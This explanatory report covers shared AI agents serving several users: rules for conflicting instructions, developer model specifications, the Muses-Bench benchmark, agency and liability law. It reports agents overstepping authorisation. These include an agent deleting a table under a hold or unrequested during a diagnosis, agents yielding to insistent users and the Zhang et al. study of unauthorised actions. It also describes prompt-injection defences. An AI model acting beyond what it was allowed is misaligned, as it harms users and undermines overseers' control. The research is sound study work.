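| Each person decides on their own subject | The hold stands, because Ana is responsible for the database | The table contains invoices, which are Chloe's subject |
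| The latest instruction wins | The hold stands for now | Ben repeats his request at 14:10 |
| The owner sets a rule in advance | The hold stands if the IT engineer's rule gives holds priority | The rule mentions deleting tables but not moving them to an archive |
| Everyone affected must consent | The table stays, because Ana objects | One person blocks every clean-up for years |
| The agent pauses and asks | The table stays while the agent waits | The agent asks in the channel, and Ben answers |

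Under all six rules, the agent should have kept the table at 14:20, so deleting it was a mistake. In harder cases, the rules lead to different outcomes. Suppose Ana asks the agent to delete a table, and three minutes later Chloe asks it to keep the table until the auditors have checked some invoices. Rank doesn't help if the two are equals, and each can say that the matter falls within her subject. Following the latest instruction favours Chloe only because she wrote second.

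Chloe doesn't have permission to change the database, but she shouldn't need it to ask the agent to leave the database alone. A company could let anyone stop an action that is hard to undo, and let only authorised people start or resume it. To prevent Ben from blocking Ana's work indefinitely, a hold could expire after a day unless the person responsible for the subject confirms it. Letting anyone stop an action works badly when the delay itself causes harm. If a table of customer data has leaked onto a public website, a one-day hold on removing it could be worse than a mistaken deletion.

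Requiring everyone's consent has a similar difficulty. If deleting the table needs unanimous consent, Ana can block it alone, but if the hold also needed unanimous consent, Ben could block that. The company has to decide what happens when people disagree, and that decision settles most disputes. It also has to decide who is affected, because a colleague in another department may use the table every month without having joined the chat.

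An agent that pauses for approval needs a suitable person to ask. South describes an OpenID standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which lets an agent request approval from someone outside the conversation while it continues the rest of its work. The agent then doesn't have to ask Ben to approve his own request, but the company still has to specify whether such requests go to Ana, Chloe or their manager.

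A sensible policy would combine several of these rules. The software would check permissions first and then apply the owner's written rules, which should mostly specify who decides on which subject. If those don't settle the matter, the agent would pause only the disputed step and ask a person named in the policy. Rank is useful mainly for choosing that person. When one person gives conflicting instructions, the agent should follow the latest, since Ben is entitled to change his mind, but timing is a poor way to choose between Ben and Ana.

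### What AI developers' published rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. That version includes an updated "chain of command", which explains which instructions apply and how a model should resolve conflicts between them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

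This order settles a conflict between the operations agent's developer and Ben, but it doesn't rank Ana against Ben, because both are users. The developer can rank them by stating in the agent's standing instructions that Ana's holds on the database take priority. Ben's request would then conflict with the developer's instruction, which outranks it.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) also has three levels: Anthropic, operators (the companies that build products with Claude) and users. It deals more directly with several users. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise them, and a user may have authority in one area but not in another. This rule, that each person decides on their own subject, suits a team like Ana's. But the operator has to list the subjects, and the model still has to work out which one a message belongs to.

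The new Model Spec also covers what a model should reveal to other people. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. ChatGPT should leave out the user's pregnancy, mentioned in a different conversation. The model has permission to read this information because it belongs to the user, but it has to recognise that the colleagues are a different audience.

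Both documents describe intended behaviour. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so a company that wants to know whether an agent will respect Ana's hold has to test the agent.

### A benchmark with several users

Yang and colleagues built such a test, called Muses-Bench, and ran it on 26 models. They describe the agent's task with a formula:

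```
choose the action a that maximises
    w1·U1(a; C1, p1) + w2·U2(a; C2, p2) + ... + wN·UN(a; CN, pN)

subject to
    a is in F(C_share, Π)
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* is an action, such as giving an answer, calling a tool or refusing to disclose something.
- *N* is the number of users. The numbers 1 to *N* refer to individual users.
- *U* is how good the action is for a user, including whether it completes the user's task and protects the user's privacy.
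- *C* is the user's private context, such as a calendar that others can't see.
- *p* is the user's level of authority.
- *w* is the weight the agent gives to the user. Somebody outside the model sets it, and it can't be negative.
- *C_share* is the information that the users share.
- *Π* is the written policy.
- *F* is the set of actions that the policy allows.

The last line of the formula changes the outcome for Ben and Ana. Suppose that Ana's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, that the deletion is worth +10 to Ben and −3 to Ana, and that waiting is worth 0 to each. The weighted total for the deletion is 10 − 6 = +4, so by that total alone the agent should delete the table, even though Ana counts double. But under the policy in Muses-Bench, an agent may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority. This removes the deletion from *F*, so the agent has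 to leave the table alone, however much the deletion is worth to Ben.

The benchmark has three scenarios, each with fixed rules:

- In the instruction scenario, two to ten users with stated levels of authority make requests, some of which conflict. For example, a chief executive halts the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue it. One test checks whether the agent accepts the right requests and another whether it carries them out correctly.
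- In the access scenario, the agent guards a confidential resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Others try to get in by claiming false authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role.
- In the meeting scenario, the agent has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of the cases, people reveal some of their constraints only when asked.

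The scores for choosing requests combine two kinds of error. If only Ana's hold is valid and the agent also accepts Ben's request, it scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 67%. The table shows four of the stronger models.

| Score out of 100 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right requests | 89.0 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 96.9 |
| Carrying them out | 92.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 89.3 |
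| Keeping information from unauthorised users | 98.1 | 91.1 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Giving information to authorised users | 92.9 | 84.1 | 73.9 | 60.4 |
| Scheduling meetings | 80.1 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 68.5 |

#### Accuracy under conflict

Models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, violating more than twice as many requirements. GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2% to 91.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, fell from 86% to 62%.

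At least for the two stronger models in a control experiment, harder requests rather than disagreement between users seem to make the conflict cases difficult. Yang and colleagues took the requests of the users with the most authority from those cases and gave them to four models one user at a time, with nobody disagreeing. GPT-5.2 scored 77.7%, almost the same as with the conflict (77.3%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse, at 66.5% compared with 73.6%. The two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, improved by 5.8 and 11.0 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the four, so its drop may come from either the harder requests or the disagreement.

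#### Privacy and usefulness

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed anything to an unauthorised user, but it failed to give authorised users what they asked for about 40% of the time, so a company that measured only leaks would overrate it. Claude Sonnet 5 served authorised users much better but leaked more. GLM-5.3 did well on both, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable.

Privacy also declined as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In a separate analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, privacy fell from 98.6 to 77.8 between the first and last responses, while usefulness rose from 94.7 to 96.7. A company would not detect this decline in privacy by testing its agent with a single question from Ben.

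Having other people in the conversation affected the models differently. When Yang and colleagues removed the other users from the access scenario, all four models they tested served authorised people better. But GPT-5.2, which had leaked nothing in a group, leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker. The presence of legitimate users seems to have reinforced the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score, by contrast, fell about three times as far in a group as with the attacker alone. A company therefore can't use tests with one user to predict how an agent will behave in a team chat, or the reverse.

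#### Written policies and filters

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues gave the model a clearer policy, with a verified list of each user's identity, role and authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts. They also tested a filter that removed all requests except those from the users with the most authority before the model read anything. The filter was an "oracle", meaning the researchers gave it the correct answer about whose requests to keep.

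The table shows how accurately each model carried out instructions in conflict cases.

| Model | With the written policy | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% → 68.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9% → 81.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5% → 45.5% | 49.5% → 64.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2% → 67.5% | 60.3% → 55.2% |

With the policy, only the fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rise for Qwen3-30B are clearly larger than chance. With the filter, only the rise for GPT-4o-mini is clearly larger than chance. A company therefore can't assume that a written policy will help, and should test it with the model it uses. The filter can also remove context that the model needs. If the agent saw only Ana's message about holding all database changes, it might not know that Ben had a clean-up waiting.

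These results concern a filter on what the model read, so they do not count against permission checks at the database, which control what the agent can do.

#### How far the results apply

A language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in the access and meeting scenarios. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead, success in the meeting scenario fell by 3 to 28 points. Real colleagues might be easier or harder to deal with than either model. People rated 60 of the access and meeting cases and mostly found them plausible, but this shows only that the situations could occur in a company.

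The hierarchy is also much simpler than those in most workplaces. In the instruction scenario, each user has a number from 1 to 10, and instructions from the user with the higher number always take priority. One number per person can't represent Ana's authority over the database and Chloe's over payments. The benchmark tests whether an agent follows a clear rule, so a high score does not show that the agent could settle the dispute about the invoices.

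### Why users may exaggerate

The formula assumes that the agent knows what each action is worth to each user. In practice, the agent has to learn this from what people write or do, and people who know it does so may mislead it.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study the problem mathematically in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps one person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. Both want the same outcome, so the person has good reason to be honest. With several people, the robot tries to do what is best for the group while each person wants what is best for themselves, so someone may gain by misrepresenting their preferences.

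The robot needs a way to combine their preferences. It could choose the option with the highest total, or the one that is best for whoever does worst. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe rate two options from 0 to 10:

| | Delete now | Wait until Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 9 | 3 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 3 |

Deleting the table wins on the total, while waiting wins on the lowest rating. Under either rule, the loser can gain by lying. If the agent uses the total, Ana can claim to rate deleting 0 and waiting 10, which changes the totals to 14 and 18, so waiting wins. If it uses the lowest rating, Ben can claim to rate waiting 0, and the agent will delete the table.

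A better formula can't fully solve this. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. If a procedure involves no chance and gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what the others do, it must either let one person decide or allow only two possible outcomes. With just two options, a majority vote resists manipulation, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Once "archive the table" becomes a third option, a majority vote can be manipulated too.

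This has some practical value because misleading a learning system can be easy. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), gives a fast method for working out how one person should exaggerate their likes or dislikes to bias a common kind of learning system. The paper cites Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Pranksters fed it extreme messages and had it repeating racist comments in less than 24 hours.

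The proposed remedy is to have people demonstrate their preferences by doing real work that benefits them directly, so that a misleading demonstration wastes their own effort. If they care enough about that benefit, nobody gains from misleading the robot. Even if they care less about it, there are fewer opportunities for manipulation. In an example with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that allow manipulation falls from one third to one ninth when the direct benefit counts as much as the final result.

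In a team chat, however, Ben can write "URGENT" in front of every request with almost no consequence. Shapira and colleagues found that agents tended to give in to whoever was most insistent, which rewards this habit. A company could limit each person to a few urgent requests a month, or charge the cost of urgent work to the requester's team. The proofs don't cover these measures, but the measures follow the same idea.

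The theorem also gives a reason to let each person decide on their own subject. Each person is then a dictator over that subject, and Ana gains nothing by exaggerating how much she wants a hold if her word is final. But people may misdescribe the subject instead. Ben could call the deletion a "log clean-up", so the software should determine the subject from the table that the command affects, not from his description.

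### Does a hierarchy entrench power?

A rule that the higher-ranked user wins can make existing inequalities worse. Junior staff and contractors such as Ben can argue with a human colleague, who may be persuaded or quietly help them. An agent that follows rank will refuse them every time, even when they are right. Seniority would then decide many small matters that people previously settled without it.

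Yang and colleagues raise this problem and say that the hierarchy in Muses-Bench is a setting for the test, not a recommendation. They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that others can inspect, based on factors such as who owns a resource, who has delegated authority and who has consented. They also argue that people should be able to contest the agent's decisions.

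This answers the objection to the benchmark, but only part of the objection to agents. Senior people will usually write the policy, and they may write it to favor their own rank. A written policy still helps, because Ben can point to a rule that gives the head of sales control over the database and ask why it exists, which he can't do with a tendency a model learned in training.

One model showed signs of deferring to job titles. Yang and colleagues ran a version of the instruction scenario that gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, and told the models that authority followed responsibility for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 6.7 points lower than in a version where titles and authority matched. The other three models' accuracy hardly changed. A company that gives a junior engineer control over the database should check that its agent doesn't defer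 to the manager instead. Leaving job titles out of what the model reads may help.

### When the agent overrules someone

People can contest a decision only if they know about it. If the agent silently drops Ben's request, he may assume that it is still working, ask again, or find another way to delete the table. The audit record should already contain the competing instructions and the rule that the system applied. When the agent overrules someone, the record should also state:

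- what the agent did instead, and whether anyone can still reverse it
- who can change the decision
- whom the agent told, and when

The explanation people receive should cite the recorded rule. If the model writes its own explanation afterwards, it may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

Different people need different information:

| Person | What to tell them | When |
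|---|---|---|
| Ben, whose request the agent refused | Which request it refused, which rule applied, and whom he can ask to reconsider | Immediately |
| Ana, who ordered the hold | That her hold is blocking Ben's clean-up, and when it ends | Immediately |
| The person named to settle disputes | Both instructions and the step that is waiting | If no rule gives a clear answer |
| The IT engineer who owns the agent | How often each rule overrules people, and whom it affects | In a regular summary |

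The summary for the engineer could show the kind of imbalance that worries Yang and colleagues. If the agent refuses contractors ten times as often as employees, the policy may be unfair, or contractors may be asking for things they aren't allowed to do. The company can investigate both explanations, but it would not see the pattern from individual refusals.

The agent has to check who is allowed to see its explanation, as it would for any other answer. Suppose it refuses Ben's request because Chloe has told it privately that lawyers need the table. Telling Ben about a possible lawsuit would be a leak, but the agent could still tell him that a hold applies and whom to ask about it.

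Before the agent overrules a hold, it should warn the person who ordered the hold. A message to Ana at 14:21 that the table is gone would be accurate and well documented, but too late for her to do anything about it. If the action can't be undone, the agent should leave the table alone until she has had a reasonable chance to respond. An emergency can justify a shorter wait if the policy defines in advance what counts as an emergency and who may declare one.

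## Does knowing who gave an instruction settle who is responsible?

Suppose the company has fixed its records, so that every message has a verified sender and every command links to the messages the agent was acting on. An investigator can now find out who asked for what. In each of the following cases, that still does not identify one person who was behind the deletion:

- In September Ben gives the agent a standing order to delete any table that nobody has used for 30 days. In October Chloe asks it to move her reports from the table invoices_2019 to a newer one. Nobody else uses the old table, so a month later the agent deletes it, shortly before the auditors ask for it.
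- Ana and Ben each ask the agent to delete the table customers_2015. Either request would have been enough.
- Ana asks the agent why a nightly report is slow. The agent finds that a table called old_logs is slowing it down, deletes the table, and tells her that the report is fast again. Nobody had mentioned deleting anything.

### Dividing up the cause

Under a common counterfactual test, an instruction caused the deletion if the deletion would not have happened without it. By this test, Chloe and Ben both caused the deletion of invoices_2019, because the table would have stayed in use without Chloe's request and sat unused without Ben's order. Neither Ana nor Ben counts as a cause of the deletion of customers_2015, because either request alone would have led to it. American courts have faced the same problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone.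 Many courts treat each fire as a cause.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work, gives an answer in both cases. Imagine that the instructions arrive one at a time, and credit each person with the change their instruction makes when it arrives. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average. If *v* is 1 when a set of instructions leads to the deletion and 0 when it does not, the calculation is:

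```
Shapley value of a person = average, over all orders, of
    v(instructions up to and including theirs) − v(instructions before theirs)

                        Ben first   Ben second   average
invoices_2019,  Ben         0           1          1/2
invoices_2019,  Chloe       1           0          1/2
customers_2015, Ben         1           0          1/2
customers_2015, Ana         0           1          1/2
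```

The second person to ask completes the deletion of invoices_2019, while the first person to ask completes the deletion of customers_2015 and the second request changes nothing. Each person gets a share of one half in both cases.

These halves depend on whom the investigator counts. Both deletions were possible only because the IT engineer had let the service account delete tables. If the engineer is included, all three people get one third each for invoices_2019, because the deletion needed all of them. For customers_2015, the engineer gets two thirds and Ana and Ben get one sixth each, because the deletion needed the engineer but only one of the requests. The investigator cannot determine from any log whether to include the engineer, or whether to include the company that trained the model.

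The calculation also requires knowing what the agent would have done if it had received only some of the instructions. A language model may act differently on different runs, so *v* is a probability that someone would have to estimate. If Ana's request alone would lead to deletion 90% of the time, Ben's alone 50%, and both together 95%, Ana's share is 67.5 percentage points and Ben's is 27.5.

Knowing exactly how much each person contributed to an outcome doesn't settle how much each is to blame. Suppose Chloe knew about Ben's standing order and moved her reports so that the agent would destroy the invoices before the auditors saw them. Her Shapley value would still be one half, but most people would blame her far more than Ben. If she had never heard of the order, it would be hard to blame her at all. The calculation leaves out what people knew, what they intended and what their job required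 of them. Its shares must also add up to the whole outcome, whereas two people can each be fully to blame for something, and sometimes nobody is to blame.

The results are worst for old_logs. Ana only asked why a report was slow, but the agent would not have looked at the database without her question, so she passes the counterfactual test. She also gets a Shapley value of 1 because she is the only person who gave an instruction.

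### Actions that nobody requested

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested how often agents do more than the user authorised. They started from 44 documented cases in news reports, online forums, legal documents and research. For each case, they wrote down the instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions it did not cover. In one example, a user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum but not post there. The agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix.

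They expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. They ran each task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that turns a model's output into actions), for 6,864 runs in total. As with the operations agent's service account, nothing technical prevented the unauthorised actions. A simulated user could answer the agent's questions.

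| Runs | Share with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Lowest of the 24 configurations (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 10.5% |
| Highest of the 24 configurations (GLM 5.3) | 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Malicious instruction and ordinary pressure, in 87 matched pairs | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Action directly harmful and not directly harmful, in 91 matched pairs | 17.9% and 20.8% |
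| Agent asked the user before finishing, and did not ask | 14.0% and 21.6% |

A company that only checked whether the agent finished its work would miss most of these actions. Among the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. Better protection against attackers would not be enough either, because ordinary pressure led agents to take unauthorised actions more often than malicious instructions did. The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance.

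The odds of an unauthorised action were 40% lower in runs where the agent asked the user first, after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This looks promising, but the agents chose when to ask, so requiring them to ask might not have the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate in everyday work may be much lower. But they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other oversteps. The tasks were also short and each had one user, so the results do not show how agents behave when several people's instructions overlap.

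For old_logs, the log should record that Ana asked for the diagnosis and that nobody asked for the deletion. Recording "unknown" for the deletion would suggest that an investigator might still find someone who asked for it.

### Inferring the cause from the agent's history

If the log does not link a command to a message, an investigator can try to infer the link. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) starts with a specific question about an action, because "Which rule allowed this deletion?" and "Where did this table name come from?" may lead to different messages. The answer is the step that first supplied the basis for the action, together with the later steps that carried that basis forward.

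The method doesn't need access to the agent's own model. Three small open models read the history, and the software measures, for each model, how strongly each step favours the actual action over an alternative that leaves out the detail in question. It combines this measure with how closely the step's wording relates to the question. If all three models rank the same step first, the method returns that step. Otherwise, another language model chooses from their top candidates.

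Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 questions about recorded agent runs and used 1,041 of them for the main test. Their method found the right source for 64.5%, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models they asked directly. Both recovered the intermediate steps exactly for only about 30%. A newer model might do better, but the method picks the wrong source for about one question in three, so investigators should use it only to decide where to look first. Liu and colleagues warn that its results do not show what happened inside the agent's model or determine which individuals are responsible.

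#### Running the agent again

Another approach is to change the history and see whether the agent still does the same thing. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, use this to stop attacks in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions. Before the agent uses a tool, their software goes through these steps:

1. It rewrites the outside material so that it sounds less like a command. An order to send a report, for instance, turns into a remark that, according to the text, somebody ought to send one.
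2. It gives the model the user's request, the agent's actual past actions and the rewritten material, and asks for the next step again. Keeping the past actions fixed prevents small differences from accumulating.
3. If the model proposes an equivalent action, the software lets the original one go ahead. Otherwise it concludes that the outside material was behind the action and blocks it.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, four standard attack types succeeded 16.9% of the time on average without this defence and never with it. Attackers who knew how the defence worked and had up to 200 attempts succeeded in 6.6% of 61 sampled cases, or 9.8% with Llama 3.3. These figures measure how well the method blocks attacks, not how often it correctly identifies a cause. The method also produces false positives. Llama's completion rate on travel tasks fell by roughly 20% because the second run sometimes differed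 from the first for no important reason.

AttriGuard separates the user's wishes from outside material, but not one user's wishes from another's. A company could adapt it by running the agent again without Ben's message. However, the agent would still delete the customers_2015 table because of Ana's message, and if the company removed Ana's message instead, the agent would still delete the table because of Ben's. The software would have to remove messages in combination, and 20 messages have more than a million combinations. Each combination might also need several runs, because results varied somewhat between runs in tests by He and colleagues, even with settings meant to make them repeatable.

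#### Why neither method can supply a missing name

Both methods can use only what is in the history. Suppose it contains the line "Clear out old customer tables" with no sender. A good method may correctly find that this line led to the deletion. But the history would be the same whether Ben or Chloe typed it, so any method that reads only the history, even one with a better model, would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. The writing style might offer a clue, but a weak one in a team where people copy each other's requests. The investigator needs evidence from outside the history, such as the chat platform's login records.

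### What agency law covers

In law, an agent is normally a person or a company that acts for a principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, defines agency as requiring the consent of both sides, which software cannot give. The law also usually starts with one principal and one agent who owes that principal loyalty. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that an AI agent instead stands between its user and the companies that trained the model, host it and built the agent. A shared agent adds more users. Lee reports in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that many scholars find agency law an intuitive way to think about AI agents, while many others are sceptical.

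Agency law, even if it applies only by analogy, shows why the requester's name may not settle a dispute with an outsider. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal has given the agent, from ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe the agent has that authority. Suppose Ben, who isn't allowed to approve payments, has the operations agent order laptops. If the company has led the supplier to treat the agent's orders as genuine, the company may have to pay. Whether Ben broke the rules is then a matter between him and the company.

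Principals usually try to escape liability by arguing that there was no agency relationship or that the agent went beyond its authority. To judge the second argument, a court would need to know what the company had allowed and what the supplier had reason to believe, and knowing that Ben gave the instruction would not establish either.

#### Electronic transactions

Statutes on electronic transactions reach a similar result more directly. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's article *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Maine's version (Maine Legislature, *§9414. Automated transaction*), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms.

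Another section of the Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Any kind of evidence can show this, including records from a security procedure. A "person" can be a corporation, so the laptop order can count as the company's act even if nobody finds out who typed the request. The Act covers dealings between two or more parties, so it would not help decide who was behind the deletion of the company's own table.

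#### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a US appeals court had to decide who is acting when software acts for a user. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for users. According to JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, a lower court had barred the assistant in March because Amazon had withdrawn its permission, even though users had consented. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August.

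The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that "whoever" means a person. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted on Eric Goldman's blog. On these facts, the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

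This seems to favour holding the requester responsible, but the ruling is narrow. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether a developer could be liable for its agent under other laws, or whether a developer with more control might itself be "accessing" a site. The case also concerned people using their own browsers, so it was fairly clear who "the user" was. With a shared agent, the user could be Ben, everyone in the channel or the company. Proving who it was may also be hard. HaystackID points out that the records may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider.

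### Liability whoever typed the request

Several other parties may be liable, and their liability doesn't divide into shares the way causation does under Shapley values. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the test as control over how the work is done, not only over its result. If Ana carelessly has the agent delete a customer's data, the company may have to compensate the customer. Ben is a contractor, so this rule may not cover him, but the company could still be liable because it runs the agent. The employee may also be liable, since *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites the Restatement's rule that human agents remain liable for their own wrongful conduct even when their principal is liable too.

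The deployer may be liable because the software cannot be. A human agent who betrays a principal can be sued, but an AI agent owes no duties, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the law must place those duties on someone else, such as the deployer. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, holds organisations legally accountable for their agents' behaviour. A German court took a similar view of AI-generated text in June. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, it held Google liable for its AI search summaries as an expression of the company's own business. The person who typed the search was not at fault, and the court rejected the defence that users could check the facts themselves.

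The developer's liability is less certain. Product liability could cover an agent with a dangerous defect. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of recent scholarship, describes Herbosch's argument that existing law can handle most of these cases, for instance by treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect. Lior would go further, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). She proposes strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, and recognising that developer and deployer can both be principals and jointly liable. She would look at who was involved, who supervised the agent and who could control it. For the operations agent, those factors point to the company more than to Ben.

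Lawmakers have not settled who is responsible. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, while experts warned that existing law might not cover agents that go rogue. Senators from both parties have since called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

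### A named owner or the requester?

Companies have to assign responsibility before the courts settle the question. One view is that a named owner should hold it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a "Responsibility Anchor", a person or organisational role with formal authority to accept or reject a system's remaining risks. Agents may do the work, but they cannot accept the risk. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the reason in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government: nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable.

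A named owner would answer for all three deletions. The owner is often best placed to prevent them too, for example by requiring a warning before the agent deletes an unused table. Somebody also has to be able to switch the agent off. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners feared agents that kept giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them.

The strongest objection is that an owner may lack the power to control the agent. The practitioners also said that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and decision. If the IT engineer cannot change the service account's permissions or pause the agent, making the engineer responsible only creates a scapegoat. An owner may also disappear. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions owners who die while their agents keep running or who hide behind shell companies, and in an ordinary company the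 owner may have changed jobs. Putting all the blame on the owner also gives everyone else less reason to be careful about what they ask the agent to do.

The opposing view is that the requester should be responsible, because they chose the goal and may know things the owner does not. If Ben tells the agent that a table is empty when he knows it is full, blaming the engineer would be unfair. But requesters often can't see the agent's permissions or other people's standing orders. Chloe, for example, couldn't have known that moving her reports would start a 30-day countdown.

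*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests a distinction between software without autonomy, which does what its users determine, and an agent that makes its own decisions, for which the owner has ultimate responsibility. The same agent can act in both ways. If Ana tells it to delete a table she has named, the agent has little left to decide, and she should answer for the choice. If she asks why a report is slow and the agent deletes something, the deletion was not her decision.

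Responsibility can be unclear even when we know who gave the instruction. When the agent Ash wiped its email set-up at a non-owner's request, Shapira and colleagues listed the non-owner, the agent, the owner, the framework's developers and the model's provider as candidates for blame. They did not choose among these candidates, and noted that questions about fault differ across psychology, philosophy and law.

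A company can use both views if it separates repairing the damage from judging people's conduct. The owner, backed by the company, should be responsible for restoring the table, dealing with anyone affected and fixing the agent, whoever made the request. Individuals should be judged on what they asked for, knew and were allowed to do. For invoices_2019, the owner would add a warning to the standing order, and Chloe would not be at fault unless she had known about the order. For customers_2015, Ana made a request she was entitled to make, while Ben asked for something beyond his permissions, even though his request didn't affect the outcome. For old_logs, the owner would have to explain why the agent could delete anything when Ana had asked for a diagnosis.
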